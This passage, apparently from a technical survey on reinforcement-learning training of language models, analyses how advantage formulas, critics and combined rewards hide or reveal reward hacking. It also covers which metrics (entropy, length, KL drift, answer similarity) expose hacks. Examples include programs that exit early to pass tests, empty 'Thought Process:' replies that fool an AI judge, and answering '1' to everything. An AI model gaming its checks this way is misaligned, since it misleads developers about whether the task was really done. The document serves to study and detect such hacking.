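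But DAPO also divides by the standard deviation. If this division protected GRPO, it should also have protected the smallest DAPO model, which hacked about as often as the RLOO one. The listed settings for DAPO include its loss averaging and a clipping limit of 0.2, but not dynamic sampling or a higher upper limit. The runs may therefore have lacked the separate clipping limits that the explanation for DAPO relies on. Averaging over all tokens gives a short refusal less weight than GRPO's averaging does, which would make the hack spread more slowly.

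RLOO and GRPO also differed in where they applied the KL penalty, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of normalization. The judge did not count refusals of risky requests as hacks, so a model that refused everything would score below 100%. RLOO's steady 67% to 68% could already be near the highest possible score.

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. That advice should not be extended to pass/fail rewards, because with them GRPO gives a rare hack a larger advantage (2.65) than RLOO does (1.0).

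### Restoring gradients to saturated groups

Several methods try to make uniform groups useful again. They assume that a group in which every response passes has solved its problem.

He and colleagues propose AVSPO (Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization), which adds invented rewards to a uniform group before computing its mean and standard deviation. These rewards serve only to shift the baseline. In an all-correct group they lie below 1, so every real response gets a positive advantage. The method adds more of them when more groups are uniform. If nearly all groups are uniform, an all-correct group of eight gets eight invented rewards, from 8/9 down to 1/9. The mean becomes 0.75, the standard deviation about 0.31, and the advantage of each real response +0.81.

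AVSPO raised average accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points over GRPO on mathematics and general reasoning tests. Applying it only to all-correct groups raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.8%, a smaller gain than on all-wrong groups. But if all eight responses are early exits, each gets an advantage of +0.81. When everything passes, the resulting equal updates roughly cancel across many groups, because making all sampled responses more likely favours none of them on average. A typical step still strengthens the exit slightly, because the policy mostly samples exits and only a rare honest rollout has the opposite effect. AVSPO therefore produces nonzero advantages but does not tend to repair the hack.

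Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They trained models only on math problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, and measured their average score on eight benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| Two invented rewards of 0 per group | 29.15 | 32.90 |
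| Extra score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Extra score for the quality of the reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| Extra score for unusual responses | 27.97 | 35.11 |

The best method prompts the policy to write wrong solutions and uses them as negative examples. When Yang and colleagues instead replaced the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one, both models averaged lower than with standard GRPO. Invented rewards of zero helped the smaller model slightly and clearly harmed the larger one. Yang and colleagues conclude that a nonzero advantage is not enough if it carries no information about which responses are better.

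The best method could do the most damage on hacked groups. Suppose a group contains six rollouts that exit early and two wrong programs that the policy wrote on request. Each exit gets an advantage of +0.58, and each wrong program gets −1.73. The wrong programs may be real attempts to merge bookings, each with one bug. Training would then push the policy away from attempting the task.

An extra score could help by adding information that the verifier lacks. A judge of reasoning quality might rank a working program above one that exits early, but only if the group still contains a working program. If all eight programs exit early, the judge can only rank the best-written one highest. Developers should therefore check whether a group's passing responses are correct before applying any of these methods to it.

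### Discounting rewards that a second score does not support

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the advantage formula to resist reward hacking. The method gives each rollout a training score and a second score, the *anchor*. If the training score is much higher than the anchor, the rollout gets a low reliability weight w, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In one experiment, a gap of up to about 0.16 left the weight at 1, and larger gaps reduced it according to

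w = exp(−2 × (gap/0.1 − 1.645))

A rollout that scores 0.7 in training and 0.5 on the anchor therefore gets a weight of about 0.49. If the training score is 0.9 and the anchor score is still 0.5, the weight is 0.009.

STAR-GRPO applies these weights before it computes the group's baseline. The order matters because a hacked reward also lowers the other rollouts' advantages. In a group with one hack at 1 and seven honest failures at 0, GRPO gives each failure an advantage of −0.38. Multiplying the hack's own advantage by 0.01 afterwards reduces it to 0.026 but leaves the failures at −0.38, so training still penalizes them as if the hack were a real success. With weights of 0.01 for the hack and 1 for the others, STAR-GRPO limits the hack's advantage to at most 0.01 and the magnitude of each failure's advantage to at most about 0.0014.

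The method also multiplies the result by the group's average reliability. Without this factor, a group of eight equally suspicious rollouts would get the same relative weights as eight trustworthy ones. This average may be more useful for monitoring than the advantages, because it can stay low as long as the anchor disagrees with the verifier, even when a uniform hack has removed the reward variance. The advantages are still zero if all the training scores are equal, so STAR-GRPO can slow a hack's takeover of the policy but cannot reverse a complete one while the training score remains the target.

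Tian and colleagues tested this form of the method by training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. One AI judge scored the answers against a list of criteria during training, a second provided the anchor, and a third, not used in training, evaluated the results. The third judge gave the model a score of 0.317, compared with 0.271 for a model trained with GRPO. The training judge scored it slightly lower than the GRPO model, at 0.549 compared with 0.564, so a developer who looked only at the training score would have preferred the GRPO run. Most of the overcrediting remained: the share of criteria credited by the training judge but not by the third judge was 22.0%, compared with 24.6% under GRPO.

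Another experiment used a reward model with a different vocabulary from the policy's. The flawed setup passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, which could therefore score a different text from the one the policy had written. Under GRPO, the score rose from −1.9 to 9.6, and responses reached the 2,048-token limit by step 235. Under STAR-GRPO, the score of the correctly converted text rose from 3.1 to 4.9, but in this case the method also used that score as its training target. The average reliability never fell below 0.98, so the better target probably accounts for most of the improvement.

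Tian and colleagues also proved that a single score cannot always distinguish a clean model from a hacked one, which agrees with Moya and colleagues' result. A second score helps only if the hack affects the two scores differently. If both scores come from test runners that count exit code 0 as a pass, a rollout that exits early with code 0 scores 1 on both, so the gap between them is zero and the rollout gets full weight.

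## Batch-wide normalization, learned critics and combined rewards

The group-based algorithms compare each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so a prompt stops contributing once all its rollouts exit early. Other schemes compare rollouts across the whole batch or with a second network's prediction, and many runs add several rewards together. These schemes can keep producing sizeable advantages after all of a prompt's rollouts use a hack, and in some cases after the whole policy has adopted it.

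### REINFORCE++ on a batch of four prompts

REINFORCE is a classic policy-gradient algorithm that weights each response by its reward. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, subtract a KL penalty from the reward and then standardize the result over the entire batch:

Aₜ = r − β Σ log(π(yᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ)), summed over the tokens from position t to the end

advantage = (Aₜ − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + ε)

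Here π is the policy that generated the rollouts, π₀ is the reference model and ε is a small constant. The method works even with one rollout per prompt. A variant for harder tasks first subtracts the group's average reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It applies the KL penalty as a separate loss.

Suppose a batch has four prompts with four rollouts each, ignoring the KL penalty. On two prompts, every rollout exits early and earns 1. On each of the other two, all four rollouts attempt the task honestly, but only one passes and earns 1, and the rest earn 0. Ten of the 16 rollouts earn 1, so the batch mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Batch-wide normalization therefore gives each early exit and each honest pass an advantage of 0.375/0.484 ≈ +0.77, whereas a group baseline gives the early exits zero.

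| Prompts hacked | Average reward | Early exit, REINFORCE++ | Honest failure, REINFORCE++ | Early exit, group baseline | Honest failure, group baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.44 | +1.13 | −0.88 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.625 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.81 | +0.48 | −2.08 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 | none left | 0 | none left |

The +0.77 arises because two prompts pass far more often than the rest of the batch, a difference that the group baseline removes. A high pass rate is a good reason to read their rollouts if the two prompts are among the hardest in the training set, but it is unremarkable if they are easy. Once every prompt is hacked, no difference between prompts remains, and both versions give zero.

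The drawback is that training keeps reinforcing the exits it samples. As with AVSPO, the equal advantages cancel only on average. Suppose the policy exits early 99% of the time on a prompt and writes working code 1% of the time. About 96% of groups of four then contain only exits, and each of those groups strengthens the exit slightly. In a simple model with just these two responses, one working program weakens the exit 99 times as much as one exit strengthens it. But if working code becomes too rare to appear again during the run, nothing offsets the drift toward exiting.

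Batch-wide normalization also penalizes the last honest failures severely. In a group of eight, standardized advantages cannot exceed √7, or about 2.65, in magnitude, although Hu and colleagues argue that GRPO's advantages can explode when a group's rewards are nearly equal. In a batch of 1,024, the limit is √1023, or about 32, and a single failed attempt among 1,023 early exits receives an advantage of about −32. The standard deviation of the advantages is still 1, as it was at the start of the run, so a chart of it does not reveal the problem.

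Hu and colleagues' evidence about hacking is indirect. In a chat experiment, GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, which they took as a sign of reward hacking, while REINFORCE++ drifted less. But the two models scored 46.8 and 46.7 on a benchmark of difficult user requests, so GRPO's extra drift did no visible harm there. In another test, they trained on only 30 competition problems. GRPO reached 95.0% on those problems and 0% on the next year's competition, compared with 71.0% and 2.5% for REINFORCE++. This is memorization, which can be detected by testing on new problems, unlike an early exit.

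### PPO and its critic

PPO gets its baseline from a *critic*, a network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), methods without a critic are now the default for language models, partly because the critic is usually a full-sized language model itself. PPO variants still help on tasks with long chains of reasoning.

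Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, give the standard formulas. Let V(sₜ) be the critic's prediction before token t and rₜ the reward at that token. PPO computes

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

If the only reward R comes at the end and γ = λ = 1, a common choice, the intermediate predictions cancel and

Aₜ = R − V(sₜ)

Training moves the critic's prediction at every token toward R by minimizing the squared error. The best prediction is therefore the average reward from that point on, and the critic has no other information about whether a response is correct. If a share h of the rollouts for a prompt exit early and honest attempts pass with probability p, the ideal prediction at the start is p + h(1 − p). The early exit's advantage at its first token is then

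1 − [p + h(1 − p)] = (1 − p)(1 − h)

With p = 0.05, it falls from 0.95 when the hack first appears to 0.475 when the hack's share reaches 50%, and to 0.095 at 90%.

A real critic lags behind the policy. As a rough model, suppose each training step closes 10% of the gap between the critic's prediction and the current average reward. If the hack becomes uniform while the critic still predicts 0.3, the advantage starts at 0.7, halves about every seven steps and takes about 40 steps to fall below 0.01. Under GRPO, the advantage would be zero immediately. During those steps, PPO gives every early exit a positive advantage even though the rewards no longer vary. Subtracting the average prediction from the average reward reveals this lag, but a critic also lags when a model improves without hacking.

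An accurate critic could even help locate an exploit while it is rare. Its prediction would jump from perhaps 0.3 to nearly 1 at the token that completes the exit line. Li and colleagues found, however, that critics in mathematics runs missed many such changes. They compared the predictions with the success rates of repeated continuations from the same point, and the success rates often jumped where the predictions stayed nearly flat. One cause is the training target. For a response of T tokens with predictions vₜ and average prediction v̄,

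(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The last term penalizes any variation within the response. Training the critic at only three well-separated positions per response reduced its error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the response. This could make the critic's prediction jump more sharply at an exploit, though nobody has tested this. It would not help with a uniform hack, because even a perfect critic would predict 1 from the first token onward, as it would on a task the model has mastered.

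### Why explained variance stops being informative

The usual measure of a critic's quality is *explained variance*:

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that the critic does no better than a constant. During ordinary PPO training, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) measured a rise from 0.52 to 0.79 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, recorded low values for about the first 150 steps on a puzzle game, together with large, noisy updates. They also split the measure into its parts:

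EV = (S − E) / (S + N)

S is the variance of the true expected reward between states, E is the variance of the critic's errors and N is the randomness of the outcomes. The denominator is the variance of the rewards, which falls to zero when a hack becomes uniform.

A critic whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 has E = 0.0025. When 30% of rollouts pass, the total variance is 0.21, and if S is 0.10, explained variance is 0.46. Suppose that later 511 of 512 rollouts pass and nothing in the prompt predicts the one failure. S is now about zero, N is 0.00195 and explained variance is −1.3, although the critic's errors are no larger. If the last failure also disappears, the formula divides by zero, and the logged value depends on the software.

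This drop can look like a broken critic. Pan and colleagues' algorithm switches to the batch average whenever explained variance is zero or negative, which makes every advantage exactly zero in a uniform group. Logging the two variances separately avoids the confusion. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that the numerator, Var(R − V), is the variance of the advantages when λ = 1.

None of the PPO studies discussed here tracked a critic while a known hack spread, so the decay times and the fall in explained variance are calculated rather than measured.

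### What remains when correctness stops varying

Many developers add terms for length, format or style to the correctness reward. Once every rollout passes the tests, rewards differ only because of those terms, and GRPO enlarges the differences as it did with the 0.01 length penalty.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if reward terms are uncorrelated and groups are large, the correlation between a term and GRPO's advantage is the term's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Suppose half of the rollouts pass, and an AI judge adds a style score whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. The correlation between those errors and the advantage is 0.02/0.5004, or about 0.04. If all rollouts exit early and pass, and only the errors still vary, the correlation becomes 1. Training then makes full-sized updates in response to noise, and the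 share of zero-variance groups is zero even though every rollout uses the hack.

A KL penalty inside the reward has a similar effect, but always pushes in the same direction. Suppose its weight β is 0.01 and half of the early exits have a total drift of 10. The other half hide the exit line in ordinary-looking code and have a drift of 4. The first half earn 0.90 and the second half earn 0.96. Standardization turns this 0.06 gap into advantages of −1 and +1, so training favours the better-disguised exit.

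### Multi-reward hacking

An added reward can also displace correctness before correctness saturates. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues analysed a policy that chooses between two useful actions. The easy action always earns the added reward and earns the correctness reward with probability η. The other action earns both with probability η. Otherwise it earns correctness alone with probability ρ, or nothing. If the developer averages the two rewards, the easy action's expected lead is

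½(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive unless η or ρ equals 1. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy action's reward averages 0.55 and the other's averages 0.505. Li and colleagues proved that, in an idealized form of GRPO, the easy action eventually takes over from any starting point.

They then trained language models on mathematics with one of two added rewards, either for answers under 200 tokens or for negative final answers, which are correct on only about 5% of problems. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. Pass@4 is the share of problems that at least one of four attempts solves.

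| Training reward | Pass@4 with brevity reward | Average length (tokens) | Pass@4 with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal average | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| 90% correctness, 10% added reward | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Each reward normalized separately | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 100% |
| Added reward only if correct | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

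The combined reward hides the damage. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the negative-answer reward, the correctness reward ended at 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for training on correctness alone. But the equal average of the two rewards was about 0.51 in the hacked run and would have been about 0.17 in the correctness-only run. Plotting the two rewards separately would have revealed this hack, because the correctness verifier was sound.

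A low weight did not reliably prevent the hack. In the smaller model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost 100% negative answers. When no rollout in a group solves the problem, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a reward of 0.1 for a negative answer counts as much as a reward of 1.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues developed MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward within the group before adding them, so that a reward with a large spread cannot dominate. They tested it on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training a Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and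 accuracy was 0.66, and an AI judge preferred the translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, add a second normalization over the whole batch. In their mathematics runs, a reward for short answers reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dipped, but correctness then recovered better under GDPO than under GRPO. They also write that separate normalization can reveal differences that a sum hides. Their example, in which three rollouts earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, does not show this when the rewards have equal weights, because the standardized scores are exact opposites and still add up to zero.

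These successes are consistent with the collapse in the table. Separate normalization corrects a difference in scale, but in *Multi-Reward Hacking* both rewards were 0 or 1, and one was easier to earn. It also cannot restore a correctness reward that a hack has saturated, so that reward contributes zero while length or style keeps its full influence.

The last row of the table shows a stronger remedy, which Li and colleagues call Trust-Anchored Gating. A correct and brief answer earns 1, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns 0. They choose the reward that controls the others by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. In every setting, they picked correctness. But the method depends on the verifier that checks correctness. In the calendar task, an early exit passes the tests and is brief, so it would earn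 1, while a long working program would earn 0.5.

| Scheme | What it hides | What it shows | Raw quantity to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | How small the remaining reward differences are | Prompts that pass more often than the batch average | Pass rate per prompt; reward variance before normalization |
| REINFORCE++ with a group baseline | Prompts on which every rollout passes | Prompts with mixed results | Shares of all-pass and all-fail groups, separately |
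| PPO with a critic | Whether the predicted reward comes from a hack | Rewards rising faster than the critic's predictions | Average reward and average prediction |
| Explained variance | The critic's accuracy once rewards stop varying | The critic's accuracy while they vary | Var(R) and Var(R − V) |
| Summed rewards | Which term drives the update | That some term still varies | Mean and within-group spread of each term |
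| Separately normalized rewards | The original size of each difference | Rewards that still vary, if logged one by one | Each reward before normalization |
| KL penalty inside the reward | Saturation of the verifier's reward | Differences in drift between rollouts | Verifier reward and penalty, separately |

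## What policy entropy, response length and KL drift reveal

Policy entropy, response length and KL drift describe the responses rather than their scores, so they can still be informative once all rewards are equal. But Moya and colleagues' proof implies that these metrics alone cannot establish correctness, and legitimate learning often moves them in the same direction as a hack.

### Policy entropy

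In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) calculates entropy from the full next-token distribution in two lines of code and recommends logging it from the first step. A program that stores only the probabilities of the sampled tokens can average −log p over those tokens instead. If the tokens are sampled from the policy's unmodified distribution, this gives the same value on average, with more noise.

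When a hack is short, the measured entropy depends on how it is averaged. Suppose early exits take 10 tokens and have almost no entropy, while honest programs take 200 tokens with an entropy of 0.3 per token. When 90% of rollouts exit early, the average over all tokens is still 0.21, because two thirds of the tokens come from honest programs. Averaging within each response first and then across responses gives 0.03.

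Entropy also falls in successful training, because reinforcing a response makes its tokens more likely and so concentrates the distribution. Verma recorded a fall from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in an agent that answers questions with a search tool. That run stalled as its rollouts became alike and stopped earning different rewards, though it is not known to have involved a hack. Verma logged only the endpoints and interpolated the curve between them, so the data do not show whether the fall was gradual.

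Even an entropy of 0.070 per token leaves room for a lot of variety. Over a 500-token response, it adds up to 35 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), equivalent to choosing among about 10¹⁵ equally likely responses.

Verma treats falling entropy and vanishing reward variance within groups as two signs of the same failure. They often occur together, but the rewards in a group are equal whenever all its responses pass, however different the texts are. The entropy curve also depends on the training settings, so a threshold taken from one of the later versions of the same agent would be wrong for the others. In those versions, a bonus for high entropy was either too weak to stop the fall or so strong that the output became incoherent. DAPO's higher clipping limit only delayed the fall. Entropy settled only when training stopped reinforcing the tiny fraction of tokens where high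 probability coincided most strongly with high advantage.

In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether low entropy causes training to level off. They trained Qwen3-8B three times for 1,000 steps. One run used plain GRPO throughout. The other two added an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps, one to the loss and the other to the reward, and then continued with plain GRPO. Both bonuses raised entropy while active, but neither improved final accuracy. Jia and colleagues conclude that entropy correlates with convergence and is useful as a diagnostic, but that raising it is not enough to improve the result.

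Results from their own method support the same conclusion. The method gives each prompt a fixed total reward and divides it among the successful responses, so each success counts for less once most responses succeed. Accuracy improved, by up to 12.5 percentage points on one mathematics competition, while entropy often fell. They also warn that averaged charts can hide differences between training methods. Over 12 runs of a smaller model, average accuracy levelled off smoothly as average entropy dropped, but individual methods followed different paths, so a single run may not match the average curve.

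A uniform hack lowers entropy most when the whole response becomes fixed, as when every program consists only of an exit line. If the hack is a short fixed passage in an otherwise varied response, entropy barely changes. Suppose each program opens with 200 tokens of freely worded comments, with an entropy of 0.5 nats per token, and ends with a five-token exit line that the policy writes with certainty. The average entropy is then 0.49 nats per token. The spread of the hack is just as hard to see in the entropy, because a choice between two behaviours adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to a response, which is about 0.003 nats per token over 200 tokens.

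### Response length

Response length doesn't have to be estimated, because the trainer already counts tokens. The median and the share of responses that reach the token limit are worth logging alongside the average, which can hide a mixture of very short and very long responses.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that shows how obvious a uniform hack can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four responses per question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged, unlike in a run that did not collapse.

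The trained model then answered 5,000 other questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. Almost all the rest were variations on that sentence. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses.

The policy therefore used the hack uniformly, even though the reward was not saturated. At a 90% acceptance rate, the reward variance is still 0.09, and the reward curve looks like that of a model that has learned most of its task. Response length reveals the hack because a reader knows that these questions take more than a few words to answer.

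Entropy would have been less informative. If the responses were unmodified samples from the policy, the published shares imply an entropy of about 0.3 nats per response. A typical response had about four tokens, so this is a little under 0.1 nats per token, close to the 0.070 in Verma's run.

Other hacks lengthen responses or don't change their length. In Beigi and colleagues' length experiment, the average answer more than doubled in length, while the padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' runs were not unusually long. Training without hacking can also lengthen or shorten responses, since a model may learn to check its work or to stop rambling. A change in length is therefore a reason to read the responses, but a stable length is only weak evidence that the policy isn't hacking.

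### The minimum KL cost of a hack

The direct estimate of KL drift averages log π(y) − log π₀(y) over rollouts. Summing the token terms gives the drift per response, and dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives the drift per token, which is the only figure many logs show.

A short derivation gives the least drift a uniform hack can cause. Let S be the set of responses that use the hack, and let q be the probability that the reference model produces one of them. Each response y in S then has the reference probability π₀(y) = q · π₀(y | S). If the policy produces only responses in S,

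KL(π ‖ π₀) = −log q + KL(π ‖ π₀(· | S)) ≥ −log q

because a KL divergence is never negative. The minimum occurs when the policy keeps the reference model's relative preferences within S, like the pure filter in Li, Pandey and Chen's work.

| Probability q under the reference model | Minimum drift per response (nats) | Per token, 500-token responses | Per token, 10-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|
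| 30% | 1.2 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.009 | 0.46 |
| 0.16% | 6.4 | 0.013 | 0.64 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.028 | 1.38 |

If the policy always uses a hack that the reference model used 1% of the time, its KL drift is therefore at least 4.6 nats per response. Over 500 tokens, that minimum averages less than 0.01 nats per token, which is easy to overlook on a chart. Always answering honestly on a problem the model already solved honestly 30% of the time requires a drift of at least 1.2 nats. But if the model used to solve the problem 1% of the time, learning to solve it honestly also requires at least 4.6 nats, so the size of the drift doesn't show whether the policy moved toward hacking or honest solutions.

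The last column helps explain why the collapse Zhao and colleagues saw was so visible. A reasoning model may often begin with "Thought Process:", but it rarely stops there, so q is very small for the complete response. The drift is also concentrated in a few tokens. If the model had written the same opener followed by 500 tokens of plausible nonsense, the drift per token could have been far smaller.

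Unlike reward variance, KL drift does not have to return to normal once the hack has taken over. If a share h of responses use the hack, the minimum drift is

h log(h/q) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − q))

With q = 1%, this is 0.14 nats when the hack share is 10%, 1.6 at 50%, 3.8 at 90% and 4.6 at 100%. The distance is still visible on the dashboard after the whole policy has adopted the hack, unless a KL penalty has since pulled the policy back.

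A developer can also use the formula to rule out some hacks. If the average drift is 1 nat per response, a behaviour that the reference model produced 0.1% of the time can make up at most about 22% of responses. Low drift therefore means that the whole policy can't have adopted a hack that was very rare in the reference model, though it could have adopted one that was already common. High drift rules out nothing, because training also changes wording and format in ways that don't affect the reward.

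Such a calculation depends on how the program estimates the drift. GRPO usually uses another formula for each token, which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, write as

φ(r) = r − log r − 1, with r = π₀(token)/π(token)

φ is never negative, and its average over many samples equals the KL divergence. But suppose the policy now writes a token almost every time, and the reference model gave that token a probability of 1%. The true divergence at that position is close to 4.6, while φ for the sampled token is only 3.6. The remaining nat comes from alternatives that the policy almost never samples, so it may never appear in the log. Drift also starts again from zero if the trainer replaces the reference model with a recent checkpoint partway through the run, and a hack that was already common in that checkpoint then incurs little KL penalty.

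### KL drift as a warning sign

Interest in KL drift grew out of training with learned reward models. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization pushes a policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores become unreliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this effect. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. The distance at which the true reward peaked depended on the reward model, so the result does not provide a KL limit that applies to every reward model.

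*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical paper from 2024, showed that even a small KL drift can be unsafe. If a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, a policy can get a very high average reward by producing the overrated responses very rarely, so it stays close to the reference model while gaining nothing in true quality. Pass/fail rewards prevent this because no single response can earn more than 1. A hack has to become common to raise the average much, and that produces the KL drift shown in the table.

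The idea that a policy near its reference model is safer also assumes that the verifier is reliable there. A test runner that counts exit code 0 as a pass will wrongly pass a program that exits early with that code, however close the policy is to its reference model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a strong penalty for leaving the reference model seemed to backfire. The researchers trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, with weak, medium and strong penalties, and then optimized each against learned reward models. They measured damage by adding up the amounts by which the proxy reward outgrew accuracy on mathematics problems. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the strongest penalty led to the most damage. All three versions began with entropy between 0.81 and 0.82, so their starting entropy did not predict the difference.

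This evidence is weak. Three runs would fall into any particular order one time in six by chance. The gap between proxy reward and accuracy was also negative for most of training, and it reached about −3 million in one run. Each reward was divided by its starting value, so a starting value near zero could have produced such extremes.

In an ordinary run, the timing of a KL rise may be more useful than its size, but the timing can also mislead. In Ba and colleagues' test on generated images, KL divergence jumped when the hacking began and had dropped again by the next measurement.

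### A collapse with low KL drift

Ye and colleagues studied training without an answer key. In the simplest method, majority voting, the policy writes eight responses to a mathematics problem, and every response that gives the most common answer earns the reward. The policy can therefore earn the reward for every response by giving the same answer to every problem.

Qwen3-1.7B did this, and by the last 50 steps almost all of its final answers were "1". The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, just short of the maximum of 2 for an agreed answer in the right format. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is also the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

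In longer runs, different rewards led to different kinds of collapse.

| Reward | What the policy learned | Entropy | KL drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own confidence in its response | Overconfident repetition | Fell to almost zero | Spiked |
| Agreement between answers to a problem and to its paraphrase | Uncertain, scattered output | High | Not singled out |
| Agreement with the majority | One answer for every problem | Not singled out | Low |

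No single alarm on entropy or KL drift would have covered all three cases. An alarm for low entropy would catch the first and miss the second, and an alarm for high drift would miss the third, although its accuracy was close to zero. (The published KL curves show the divergence multiplied by its weight in the loss, so they give the pattern but not the size in nats.)

The low drift under majority voting makes sense because the policy needed to change only the answer. In one example, a model asked for the sum of two numbers correctly derived −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its answer. If the starting model gave the answer 1 about 2.4% of the time, a policy that always gives it must diverge from the starting model by at least 3.7 nats, or about 0.007 per token over a 500-token solution. The run's KL penalty had a weight of 0.005, so even if it applied to all 3.7 nats,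 it would have subtracted only about 0.02 from the reward, while agreeing with the majority added 1.

Ye and colleagues point out that a penalty summed over tokens favours this kind of shortcut, because changing the reasoning adds to the penalty at many positions and changing the answer adds to it at only a few. When they measured the divergence separately, it rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens.

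They then blocked the reward from acting directly on the answer tokens, and the collapse did not occur. Letting a quarter of the usual update through was also safe, but training slowly deteriorated at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. This is good evidence that the answer tokens drove the collapse. It is less useful for interpreting a rise in these tokens' drift in other training runs. Their drift was low in the stable method partly because the reward did not train them directly, and honest training with ordinary updates might raise it too.

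When monitoring KL drift, it helps to measure it separately for each part of the response, such as reasoning and final answer, or comments and executable code. It also helps to log the largest token-level values, because a drift of 4.6 at one position is easy to see in a list but not in an average over 500 tokens. Failures may be even harder to detect when the starting model is stronger. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy under majority voting rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, a decline that would be hard to notice without the correct answers.

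### Similarity between responses to different prompts

As a model learns to solve problems, its answers to the same problem increasingly agree, because most problems have one right answer, but its answers to different problems should still differ. A hack that works everywhere makes answers alike both within a problem and across problems. Comparing responses across prompts can therefore reveal a repeated behavior that token entropy does not detect.

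A simple version measures how often two random responses to different prompts match. The shares published by Zhao and colleagues imply that two such responses were identical about 89% of the time in their collapsed run. In the majority-voting run, the measure would need to compare final answers instead of whole responses, because the final answers almost always matched while the reasoning still varied. Ye and colleagues counted the distinct final answers in each batch and found that the number fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed.

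| Situation | Final answers to the same prompt | Final answers to different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Partly agree | Mostly differ |
| Honest learning | Mostly agree | Mostly differ |
| One fixed answer for everything | Agree | Agree |
| Copying each problem's expected output | Agree | Differ, though the programs have the same structure |

The last row shows why programs must be compared at the right level of detail. Programs that hard-code expected outputs contain different values for every problem, so they look alike only after a script removes the numbers and text strings. For the early exit, the script would have to remove comments as well, or record which statement ends the program.

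The method also needs a baseline. If 2.4% of the correct answers are 1 and the policy gives that answer nearly every time, something is wrong. But if the task has only two possible answers, such as "allow" and "block", frequent matches are normal. Correct programs also share boilerplate, so the similarity among the starting model's passing responses is a better baseline than zero. The method will not find narrow hacks, such as those in Zhang's experiment.

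In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a model on open-ended writing and rewarded low entropy in the part of the response marked as the answer. The model eventually answered nearly every request with three dots. Low entropy was useless as a warning because the training rewarded it, but comparing answers across requests would have shown the same three dots almost every time.

### Likelihood under an earlier checkpoint

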